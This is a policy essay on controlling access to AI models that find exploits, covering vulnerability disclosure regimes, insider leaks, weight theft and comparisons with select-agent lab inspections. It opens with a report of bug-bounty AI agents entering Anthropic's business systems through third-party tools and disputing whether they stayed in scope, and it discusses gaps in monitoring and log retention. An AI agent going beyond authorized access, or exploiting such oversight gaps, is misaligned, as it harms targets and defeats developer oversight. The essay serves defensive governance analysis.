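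Later that month the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how they got in through third-party software. The agents, working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, reached salary details and internal chat messages about advanced models.

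凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays *The Washington Post*, gives Anthropic's side. Cathedral spent days failing to break Anthropic's own software before turning to commercial tools that Anthropic used. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The agents reached some customers' contact details, but no customer conversations with Claude or model weights. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and not fully disclosing what it had done, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Post*, thought the problem was hard but that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

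Logging worked far better here than in April. Without Anthropic's own record of the intrusion, the only account would have been Cathedral's. But Cathedral had permission to look for flaws, and the two companies still disagree about whether it stayed within that permission. Their dispute is a small version of a problem that any license holder's testers can create.

### What changes when the capability is hosted

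Williams could sell Trenchant's exploits because they were files. An approved user of a hosted model doesn't have the model's files to sell, but can still share an account, resell the service, or take the model's outputs elsewhere.

**Sharing an account** is the easiest way to pass the capability on and the most likely to be innocent. For example, a tester on deadline might lend a login to a colleague who hasn't been approved. Rules on seats, keys and login hardware make sharing harder, and a developer can look for one account in use from two distant places at once. Long hours of use are no longer a strong sign of sharing, because an AI agent may work all night while its user sleeps.

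**Reselling the service** means that an approved firm passes outsiders' requests to the model under its own name. The developer sees only the firm's accounts, so a cap on seats does not limit how many people use the model through them. A sudden increase in unrelated targets might indicate reselling, but a penetration-testing firm also works on unrelated targets, one for each client. The developer can tell the two apart only if it knows something about the firm's clients, and even the number of current contracts would help. If a firm with fifteen clients had 400 targets in a month, the developer would at least have reason to call and ask about them.

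**Carrying away results** is the most serious, because once the model has written an exploit, the user has a file that can be copied. The profit could be large. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 built exploits for about $1,000 in computing per version, while Operation Zero agreed to pay Williams $240,000 for one component. The comparison is rough, since the experiment's other costs were much higher and a broker might not have paid that much for the results. Prices should also fall as models produce more exploits, but for now an approved user with debts could plausibly make something in a weekend that sells for more than a year's salary. Williams could sell only what Trenchant had already built, whereas a user with a capable model could make new exploits.

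Hosting does give the developer a record that an insider cannot edit. A dishonest manager at a customer might control every log in the building, as Williams nearly did, but not the developer's. If an exploit turns up in a criminal's hands, the developer can search its records for the account that produced it. Customers could also include the developer in any leak inquiry, so that no manager could steer it toward a subordinate.

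That depends on the developer keeping the records until someone discovers the loss, which has taken a long time in similar cases.

| Loss | Time before it came out | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's collection | About 20 years | Investigators searched his home |
| Shadow Brokers' tools | About 3 years, judging by the newest files first released | The holders advertised them |
| Williams's sales | 30 months after the first | The FBI told Trenchant |
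| Schulte's copy of CIA tools | 11 months | WikiLeaks published them |
| Unauthorized use of Mythos Preview | 2 weeks | Bloomberg reported it |

Anthropic keeps approved Mythos users' records for 30 days by default, which would have covered the full period of only one of these losses. The table probably overstates the usual delay, because the public seldom hears about leaks that an owner catches early. Anthropic may also keep a session longer if its monitors flag it, but a user licensed to develop exploits may never trigger a flag by generating them.

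Keeping all records of approved security work for three years would be a risky remedy, because they describe unpatched flaws in banks, hospitals and operating systems and include working code to attack them. The developer would hold a collection of zero-days that intelligence agencies would want, and its own staff would become the insider threat. The CIA's complaint about historical data that stayed available indefinitely applies here.

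A developer could keep less data and still trace a leak. It could store a fingerprint of each exploit a model writes, along with the account's identity, for several years and delete the code itself after 30 days. The fingerprint would be useless to a thief, but investigators could use it to match a recovered exploit to the account that made it. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one character, so the developer would need a kind that tolerates small edits. A careful seller could still rewrite the code enough to avoid a match, though Williams, who had his employer's code and a buyer in a hurry, might not have done so.

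Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's planned replacement for retention exemptions, leaves records with the customer. This is reasonable for a bank that cannot send its code outside, but an insider with administrator access may be able to delete the records. Anthropic could reduce that risk by keeping its own count of requests and alerts, so that a gap in the customer's records would show.

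### Stolen weights

The developer loses all these advantages if someone steals the weights, because the thief could use the model as freely as Williams's buyers could use Trenchant's exploits. The size of the weights offers limited protection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which is slow to send over a network that limits outgoing traffic. But Martin accumulated about 50 terabytes by hand. Limiting traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the developer also has to control the machines from which anyone could copy the files.

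The risk comes from staff at the developer and at the cloud companies that run the model. Trenchant's experience suggests that controls should start with the most senior people. No one, including the chief executive or the head of security, should be able to copy the weights alone, and no one who can approve a copy should be able to change the log of copies. If the weights leak, people who never had access to them should investigate.

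## Choosing who learns of a vulnerability first

An approved user who follows every rule still acquires dangerous information. A bank's security team may use a cyber-capable model for a week and find a dozen flaws in software that thousands of other companies run. Telling the software's maker is the obvious first step. Deciding who should hear next is harder, because anyone who learns of a flaw before a fix exists can use it to defend or to attack, and can pass it on.

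Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes the industry's usual convention, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maker releases one before the 90 days are up. Governments sometimes depart from this by telling nobody, and some software makers do so by telling selected outsiders before the patch is ready.

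### The US government's choice between telling and keeping

For years the public knew the Vulnerabilities Equities Process mainly from a redacted document that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing. Demands for openness grew after the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's hacking tools, and the first Trump administration responded by releasing a new charter in November 2017, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default unless officials can show an overriding interest in using the flaw. It covers flaws that are both newly discovered and not publicly known.

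Ten departments and agencies sit on the review board: Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. A White House official runs the process, but the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department and perhaps has the most to lose from disclosure, does the administrative work and keeps the files.

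An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The NSA's secretariat tells the other members within one business day, and those with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If they object, the agencies have seven more business days to reach a compromise. After that the board decides, by majority vote if necessary, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. When the decision is to disclose, the agency tells the maker within seven business days if it can. Disclosing a contested flaw could therefore take four working weeks, plus any wait for the board's monthly meeting. Once a year, officials reconsider each flaw they have kept.

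Officials weigh four sets of interests. For defense, they consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely attackers are to find or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. They compare these with the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations, including whether another method would work as well. They also consider how much relations with companies and with foreign governments would suffer if the secret came out.

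The charter's exception for agreements with foreign or private partners matters most for exploits the government buys. A seller can make secrecy a term of the sale, and the agency then cannot disclose the flaw. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. It said it had nothing to submit for review because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. An agency that wants to keep a capability out of the process has a reason to buy it without an explanation of how it works, and a seller who wants to sell the same exploit to other customers has a reason to agree.

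Outsiders can barely judge the results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but it didn't say how many there were or whether it had used them first. The first published count, in ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, shows that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. It had held back 10 of them in earlier years, so the annual reconsideration does change some decisions. Nobody knows how many of the 39 the makers later patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. According to Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the number of flaws that skipped review stays in a classified report to Congress.

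The procedure, which discloses 39 flaws a year, was built for flaws that people find one at a time, but an agency with a cyber-capable model could find thousands. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 flaws would take the board more than 800 hours, so officials would have to decide by category or let software sort the flaws.

### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw the government kept was in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. The NSA's exploit for it, EternalBlue, could take over a computer without its user clicking on anything. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and gained an extraordinary amount of intelligence from it. They also said staff had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. It is not publicly known whether the flaw ever went through the formal process.

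After the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. The group published the tool a month later. WannaCry, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used it to spread on May 12. The attack disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England and led to an estimated 19,000 canceled appointments. In June NotPetya, an attack by Russian military intelligence aimed at Ukraine, used EternalBlue and stolen passwords to move through company networks worldwide. The White House put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion.

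Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments that stockpile flaws. The NSA did warn Microsoft, and a patch was available two months before WannaCry, but the agency gave the warning only because it had lost control of the tool. If it had told Microsoft five years earlier, the fix would have gone out with years of ordinary updates, and far fewer machines would have lacked it. The intelligence gathered in those five years may have been very valuable, though outsiders can't judge. The damage fell largely on hospitals and shipping companies, which had no seat on the board.

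### Microsoft's early warnings to security companies

Software makers face a smaller version of the same decision once they have a patch. Antivirus companies used to learn about a flaw only when the patch came out and had to race attackers who were studying the same patch. In 2008 Microsoft started the Active Protections Program, which gives security companies technical details before each monthly release so that their products can block attacks as soon as the patch appears.

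To join the Microsoft Active Protections Program, a company must protect a large number of Microsoft customers, develop its own protections, sign a nondisclosure agreement and not sell attack tools. New members get vulnerability details about 24 hours before the patch, and established members get them five days before. A small invited group that tests Microsoft's guidance can get them about two weeks before. The details may include proof-of-concept code, which triggers the flaw and often needs little more work to become an exploit. By 2025 the program had about 100 members, at least a dozen of them Chinese.

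One leak is proven. In March 2012, days after Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, code that triggered it appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognized a data packet from the original report, and the code contained a label that pointed to Microsoft's security team. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, saying it had broken its nondisclosure agreement. Microsoft did not say whether the leak was deliberate.

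The other two cases are suspected leaks. On February 23, 2021, Microsoft sent some members proof-of-concept code for flaws in Exchange, its e-mail server. Five days later a wave of attacks began with tools that reportedly resembled that code, and Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked it. A leak could explain that wave but not the first attacks, which began in early January, before Microsoft had told any members. Microsoft never publicly named a culprit.

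In July 2025 attackers, including three groups that Microsoft linked to China, broke into hundreds of organizations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to software makers, said Microsoft had briefed members of its early-disclosure program on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft dated the first attempted attacks to July 7, a day before the patch. The timing suggests a possible leak, but a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a public contest in May, so other people knew it was possible. The patch was also incomplete, and the much larger wave later that month may have come from attackers who studied it and found a way around it.

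Microsoft could prove the 2012 leak only because the leaked code happened to contain traces of its origin. A company that shares exploits could add such traces deliberately by giving each recipient a slightly different version. This takes little effort and would identify a careless leaker.

### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers and suppliers of network products to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them, so the ministry often hears about a flaw before a patch exists. The regulations also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports to the ministry reach other bodies, some of them connected to the Ministry of State Security,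 China's civilian intelligence agency.

The first well-known test of the rule came in November 2021, when an engineer at Alibaba Cloud followed normal international practice and privately told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that runs on hundreds of millions of devices. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

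China's rule and the American process both give a government the chance to exploit flaws before the public hears of them. The American process covers flaws the government finds or buys itself, while China's rule covers those that private companies find, which gives officials a steady supply they don't have to pay for.

In August 2025 Microsoft confirmed that it no longer gives proof-of-concept code to program members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to the government. Those members instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch. The Chinese rule may not oblige a security company to report a flaw in Microsoft's products, since the 48-hour duty covers flaws in a supplier's own products. But the ministry had punished Alibaba over an American foundation's software, so it might well expect a report anyway.

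Microsoft acted on suspicion when it sent Chinese members less detail, and sent it later, which was reasonable because the measure was mild. Expelling a company accuses it of wrongdoing and so needs proof, whereas this limit accuses nobody, although it slightly delays protection for the Chinese members' customers. The limit also depends on the legal pressure on a company, not the nationality of its staff, so it is closer to the state-control test that US law applies to select agents than to the June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models.

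### How often two parties find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that likelihood in the 2017 RAND study of a private group's exploits. Outsiders had found and disclosed less than 1% of the flaws in a typical stockpile after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year. If the yearly rate stayed constant, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that someone else would find and disclose a flaw kept for five years, as EternalBlue was.

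The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other open-source code. They estimated that at least two people independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, a much higher rate than RAND's. Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. RAND's team could count a second discovery only if the finder made it public, so it missed spies who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and colleagues looked at software that many people were searching for rewards. RAND's rate is probably too low for popular software, and Herr's is too high for obscure industrial equipment.

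AI could raise the rate at which different searchers find the same flaw, because many of them now use the same few models on the same code. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments put China at or within about a year of the models that alarmed Washington this spring. A foreign service with a similar model would plausibly find some of the same flaws first.

The best numbers come from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that entries marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to about 1,670 in early November. Duplicates made up 23% of the ledger's 7,349 entries after a few months, compared with RAND's 5.7% in a year. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, takes this as a sign that other people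 find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

That conclusion may be right, but the figure isn't strong enough evidence for it. The sudden jump looks partly like a result of record-keeping, since Anthropic updates the ledger in infrequent batches. Some duplicates may also be bugs that Anthropic's own models reported twice. Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* takes the opposite view, that different teams' findings rarely overlap, although they cluster in the same few dozen widely used pieces of code. Chainguard runs its own clearinghouse, so it has an interest in pooling everyone's findings.

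Low overlap would not be good news for defenders. Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works roughly for flaws:

total flaws ≈ (first team's finds × second team's finds) ÷ finds in common.

If two teams each find 1,000 flaws in a program and have 500 in common, the program has about 2,000, and fixing every flaw either team found would remove three quarters of them. If they have only 50 in common, it has about 20,000, and the same work would remove less than a tenth, which would hardly affect an attacker. High overlap therefore strengthens the case for disclosing, because a secret won't last and fixing a flaw takes it away from attackers too. These estimates tend to be too low because they assume that all flaws are equally easy to find.

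The Firefox experiment showed that attackers may not need to search for flaws from scratch. Computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that agents working from public clues also weaken embargoes, the agreements to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready (reported in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026).

### What Glasswing did to the people who fix software

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) is a public count of the flaws Anthropic's models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Its May figures come from VulnCheck and a message by Coopersmith (2026).

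| | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Share confirmed, of those that outside firms reviewed | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

Six security firms check the candidates by hand, which is the slowest step. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. At their pace since April, about 900 a month, they would need more than two and a half years to review the rest, even excluding the 3,225 that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked. Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

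Anthropic's main count of patches is 629. VulnCheck, which calls the record a staggering failure, counts 217 fixes, but that number covers only the ledger entries Anthropic has marked as fixed. The share of reported flaws that were patched rose from 6% in May to 12% in November. Over the same period, the number of flaws that maintainers know about and haven't fixed tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460, and each is a secret that more people now know. VulnCheck also notes that attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. That is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, since the project was meant to fix them before anyone attacked.

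In May several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports, according to a passage that longform.social quotes. In October Anthropic began offering a scanner that open-source projects can choose to use, but they have to check its reports themselves. VulnCheck found that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from the scanner. It had rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity, and nine were still waiting for a decision. A confirmation rate of 94% after expert review is weak evidence of the quality of unreviewed reports.

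All this concerns open-source code. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own software without reporting to the ledger (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*), so outsiders can't tell how many of the partners' 129,000 verified flaws have been fixed. Large companies probably do better than volunteers because they pay engineers to write patches, but nobody has published the figures.

In its ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash for each flaw, as Charlie Miller did with the Linux exploit in 2005. Readers can later check that Anthropic knew of the flaw by the time the hash appeared, and attackers can learn nothing from the hash in the meantime.

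### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate this flood of reports. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury Department runs it with the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that defends federal networks. Its job is to take in reports, check them, remove duplicates, decide which flaws are urgent, and get fixes to the organizations that need them. It also reportedly has a role in approving users of AI models.

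The reports at first traveled through VINCE, an existing system run by CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University that researchers and software makers used to exchange reports of flaws. After November 17, all reports to CISA must go through the agency's new platform, VINCE-NT, according to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*. Participation is voluntary, and most finders will keep going straight to the software maker, so Gold Eagle will see only a fraction of what AI finds. Katie Moussouris, a longtime disclosure policy specialist, told Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) in August that the analysts behind VINCE lacked the funding for a program of this size. The experts interviewed for the article saw more value in the last step, telling operators of power plants or hospitals which patch to install first, because the government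 knows what foreign spies and criminals are after.

Companies have their own reasons not to report flaws. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank reporting a flaw in its systems might be giving evidence to its regulator or to people who want to sue it. A 2015 law shields companies that share information about cyber threats, but in September *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, noted that the law would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it. It also said companies should check whether the law covered Gold Eagle.

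Moussouris also objected that a central store of unpatched flaws is "a juicy target". Greig (2026) reported in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* that the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took systems offline in November after intruders got into some of them. Nothing connects that intrusion to Gold Eagle, but the same department leads the clearinghouse. IBM, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have started clearinghouses too, so several stores could soon hold the same serious flaw.

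### Each recipient adds risk

Even one report spreads quickly inside a company. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability embargos are dead*, counts developers, the security team, managers, lawyers and executives, and arrives at a couple of dozen readers at a minimum. Suppose 24 people at each organization see a report and, as in the earlier calculation about Mythos accounts, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a year. The chance of at least one leak before the patch comes out is then

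1 − 0.999^(people × days ÷ 365).

| Organizations told | 1 day before the patch | 5 days before | 90 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 45% |
| 200 | 1.3% | 6.4% | 69% |

The rows for 50 and 200 organizations roughly match Glasswing's size at its launch and after its expansion. The last column shows what would happen if all its partners learned of every flaw as soon as it was found. The number of days of advance notice matters exactly as much as the number of people told, so Microsoft's habit of telling most members only a day or a few days ahead protects it more than its membership criteria do.

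The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, but it can be roughly checked against Microsoft's program. With 100 members and one release a month, the formula predicts about one leak in 17 years if all members are told a day ahead, and six or seven if they are told five days ahead. By 2025 the program had one proven leak and two suspected ones, though Microsoft would not have noticed every leak. The formula also leaves out break-ins, which may be the greater danger for a store like Gold Eagle's, where one intrusion would expose everything.

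Each additional organization told about a vulnerability adds about the same risk, but some add much more protection than others. The product's maker is indispensable because only it can write the official patch. The next few recipients might be security companies whose products cover most of the affected machines. The fiftieth may protect almost nobody whom the first 49 didn't already protect. Some organizations can't act on a report at all, as when a browser maker learns of a flaw in pump controllers. Gold Eagle should therefore send each report only to organizations that can act on it, and no earlier than they need it to act in time.

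## Inspecting license holders and withdrawing access

An organization that deserved its license can become careless later, and the licensor has to notice the problem and decide whether to stop the work. Officials who oversee select agents visit laboratories, read their records and rely on the laboratories to report accidents. AI developers rely mainly on records of what users ask the model to do.

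### How officials supervise a laboratory

To register, a laboratory lists its rooms, its agents, the people who will have access and the work they plan to do. Officials inspect it before issuing a certificate and usually again when the registration comes up for renewal every three years. They may also visit to approve a new room or to check that the laboratory has corrected earlier faults.

The institution's responsible official handles day-to-day supervision. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official*, a checklist for inspectors, this person must be on site and able to respond quickly to an incident, so someone reachable only by phone or video doesn't qualify. The official must also ensure that someone inspects every room containing select agents once a year and documents the results.

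The laboratory keeps an inventory of every agent in long-term storage, such as a freezer, including details of the strain. Federal regulations in the eCFR also require a record of who took a toxin out of storage, how much they took and when they returned it. Another log records the date and time that each person enters an area with select agents. Inventories can be badly wrong. In 2009 the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick stopped most of its research to count its stocks, and found more than 9,000 vials that were not in its database.

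The Federal Select Agent Program requires laboratories to report any theft, loss or release immediately and to file a full report within seven days of discovery. Material counts as lost if staff cannot account for it, even if they find it later. A release means a worker may have been exposed to an agent or the agent got past the main containment barrier, so needlesticks and spills outside a safety cabinet count.

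A laboratory with serious faults can join a voluntary corrective action plan, in which officials give technical help and track its progress. Otherwise it has 30 days to fix the faults before it risks suspension or revocation. Officials can suspend part of a registration if the problem is confined to one area. They can also refer a laboratory to investigators who can seek fines, and they report possible crimes to the FBI.

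### What the annual counts show

In 2024, the latest year with full figures, the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections and had 230 registered institutions. For 2025 it has published only a count of final inspection reports, 164. Two inspections that year found faults serious enough to require immediate action. A lapse in government funding limited the program's work for 43 days that fall.

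Accident reports have risen. The table uses the Federal Select Agent Program's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) and annual figures for 2023 and 2024.

| Year | Reported releases | Reported losses | Resulting illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 158 | 13 | 1 |
| 2023 | 215 | 8 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 9 | 0 |

Of the 273 releases in 2024, 190 happened at unregistered hospital and diagnostic laboratories, often because staff handled a patient's sample on an open bench before anyone knew it contained a select agent. Of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment after a release, 876 were at unregistered laboratories. Registered institutions reported the other 83 releases, roughly one for every three institutions.

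The number of reports depends on both how many accidents happen and what share of them laboratories report, so 100 reports could mean 100 accidents or 200 with half unreported. A laboratory with no reports may be careful, or it may be failing to report its accidents. The rise since 2020 could reflect more accidents, more honest reporting or more hospitals learning about the rule, and the pandemic may also have distorted the 2020 figure.

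The mix of reports is more informative than the total. Spills and needlesticks should greatly outnumber infections, as they did in 2024, so a laboratory that reports an infection but has never reported a spill deserves a visit. An earlier CDC study found 11 infections from 2004 to 2010 among staff at registered laboratories, who numbered about 10,000 a year. None of the infections was fatal or spread to anyone else. Robbin Weyant, a co-author, called this a success story, according to The Scientist's *Dude, Where's My SARS?* The record looks good, but the study could count only infections that were discovered.

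Eight of the nine reports of losses in 2024 resulted from record-keeping problems, and the laboratory found the missing material in the other case. Officials suspended nobody that year, but they referred one institution for investigation over its inventory and records.

### The infection Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University helped with an experiment that turned *Brucella* bacteria into a mist. GAO told Congress the following year that she was experienced with tuberculosis but had no approval or training to work with *Brucella*. She wore loose-fitting protective glasses, which were adequate for tuberculosis, but an investigation concluded that the bacteria had entered her body through her eyes.

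CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing, because she did not fall ill for more than six weeks. Her doctor first diagnosed flu. A state laboratory confirmed the infection in April, after she remembered the experiment. The university should then have told CDC immediately.

In November 2006, GAO investigators visited the university and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. All the key officials who knew about the infection were at the meeting, and none mentioned it. The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group in Austin, exposed the case through public records requests. According to the group, the university told CDC about the infection in April 2007, a year after the diagnosis.

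Inspectors returned that month, and CDC stopped the university's work with *Brucella* on April 20. On June 30 it extended the order to every select agent, the broadest suspension it had issued to any lab, according to *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP. AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) describes concerns about security as well as safety, including whether the university had a plan to keep unauthorized people away from the agents.

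CDC also found unapproved experiments, missing vials and animals, and several workers with raised antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university argued that some of them had been exposed elsewhere, one in a clinical laboratory in China, but CDC disagreed. Antibodies show that an exposure happened but not where or when, so a laboratory can disagree in good faith about whether it has an exposure to report.

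CDC would not lift the suspension until the university had corrected the faults and inspectors had confirmed the corrections. American School & University's *Texas A&M can't resume biodefense experiments* (2007) reports that university officials had hoped to restart by the end of 2007, but CDC refused. The university expected the inspectors back in early March 2008, so the full suspension lasted at least eight months.

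In early 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, then the largest penalty ever for breaking the select agent rules. The law allowed $500,000 per violation, and a government spokesman counted more than a dozen, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. The maximum was therefore over $6 million. Institutions that settle such cases, as Texas A&M did, deny liability, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Select Agents and Toxins*.

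Members of Congress asked why a nonprofit group had found the infection when CDC had not. A GAO official answered that inspectors depend on documents and honest reporting, according to CIDRAP's *House committee airs safety concerns about biodefense labs*. GAO suggested that institutions stay silent because they fear bad publicity and the loss of grants. A laboratory has a financial reason to report only if reporting costs less than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in ten and the penalty is $1 million, reporting must cost less than $100,000, and many research grants are worth more than that. Regulators should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than accidents. GAO also pointed to aviation, where investigators study mistakes without blaming individuals.

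### The suspension at Fort Detrick

The Army's institute at Fort Detrick, where Bruce Ivins had worked, lost its permission to work with select agents in 2019 because of faults that inspectors found themselves. In May 2018 a storm had flooded the steam plant that sterilized the institute's laboratory wastewater, and the institute replaced it with a chemical system that required staff to change some of their procedures. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found that staff were not following the new procedures consistently and that the new system had mechanical problems and leaks. The Army said that nothing dangerous had escaped from the laboratories.

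In July CDC suspended the institute's registration and ordered it to stop research on Ebola, plague and other select agents. CDC allowed some work to resume in November, after the institute had made corrections, and restored full permission in late March 2020.

CDC cited national security when it declined to explain its decision in detail. Chinese officials later used the shutdown to suggest that the virus behind COVID-19 had come from Fort Detrick, for which there is no evidence. A fuller explanation might not have stopped them, but secrecy made the rumor easier to spread.

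Inspections are good at finding lasting conditions, such as a leaking system or a habit of skipping steps, but poor at finding single events, especially ones the people involved want to hide. Inspectors visiting an AI license holder could likewise see whether the staff use company-controlled devices, but probably couldn't tell whether someone attacked a stranger's server last month. To find that out, the developer needs records of what each user asked the model to do.

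### How developers supervise approved users

Developers rely on automated flags and human review. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can withdraw access at its "sole discretion". Select agent officials must follow published procedures, which are slower, but a laboratory knows what to expect.

| | Registered laboratory | Approved AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the main record? | The laboratory | The developer, unless the customer has an exemption |
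| Who looks for trouble? | The responsible official yearly, and government inspectors | Software continuously, and people after a flag |
| Must the license holder report incidents? | Yes, immediately | The companies' help pages list no such duty |
| What can happen short of full withdrawal? | A corrective plan or partial suspension | Narrower access |
| What restores access? | Corrections that officials have checked | No published conditions |
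| Does the licensor publish yearly counts? | Yes | No |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many vetted users it has removed for misuse. Both have reported on malicious accounts among their users in general, but those reports don't show how often vetting failed. The select agent program publishes its figures even when they are zero. A count of removals alone would be ambiguous, as a count of releases is, because a low number could mean that users follow the rules or that monitoring is weak. To make the count easier to interpret, developers could also publish how many approved organizations they have, how many sessions their software flagged and how many of those a person read.

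The largest gap in this supervision is customers with a retention exemption. Anthropic requires any firm that sells a security product built on the program to leave retention on. OpenAI requires customers with an exemption to set up Private Safety Processing, apparently a way to check requests without OpenAI keeping them, before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. Supervision can also depend on a setting, as on Google's Agent Platform, where approved customers have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

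A flag is weaker evidence of misuse for an approved penetration tester than for an ordinary user, because the tester's legitimate work looks like an attack. The reviewer needs to know whether the target's owner agreed to the test. A developer could pick a few sessions at random each month and ask the firm for the client's written authorization to test each target. An honest firm could find the letter in minutes, while a dishonest one would have to forge it for a test it had not expected to defend.

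Withdrawing access can also do harm. A bank that loses access during a break-in may lose its best tool for finding the intruder. CDC took a better approach at Texas A&M, stopping the work with *Brucella* first and the rest only after it had found wider problems. A developer with doubts about a firm's attacks on outside systems could similarly suspend the firm's offensive access and leave its defensive access on during an investigation.

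### The case against keeping prompts

Security firms have good reason to object to retention, because their prompts describe other people's weaknesses. A tester may paste in a hospital's network map, a list of working passwords and the code of an exploit for an unpatched flaw. The firm has usually promised the hospital confidentiality. If the developer keeps the session, a company that the hospital may never have heard of will hold the hospital's secrets. Anthropic's default retention period of 30 days is also shorter than the 90 days that software makers usually get to fix a flaw, so many of the flaws in its records are probably still unpatched.

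Developers can't always keep their promises to delete records. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted them as evidence in a copyright lawsuit. The order did not cover business customers whose data OpenAI never stored, the protection that security firms want. Developers also sell security products, so a testing firm may not want a competitor to hold a record of its methods.

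One reply is that a testing firm can ask its clients for consent by adding a sentence to its contracts that names the developer and the retention period. Clients who object can ask for a test without the model. This settles the question of consent, but someone can still steal the records.

Another option is to remove the client's name and addresses before sending anything. This protects the client well but hides the target, so the developer cannot check whether its owner agreed to the attack.

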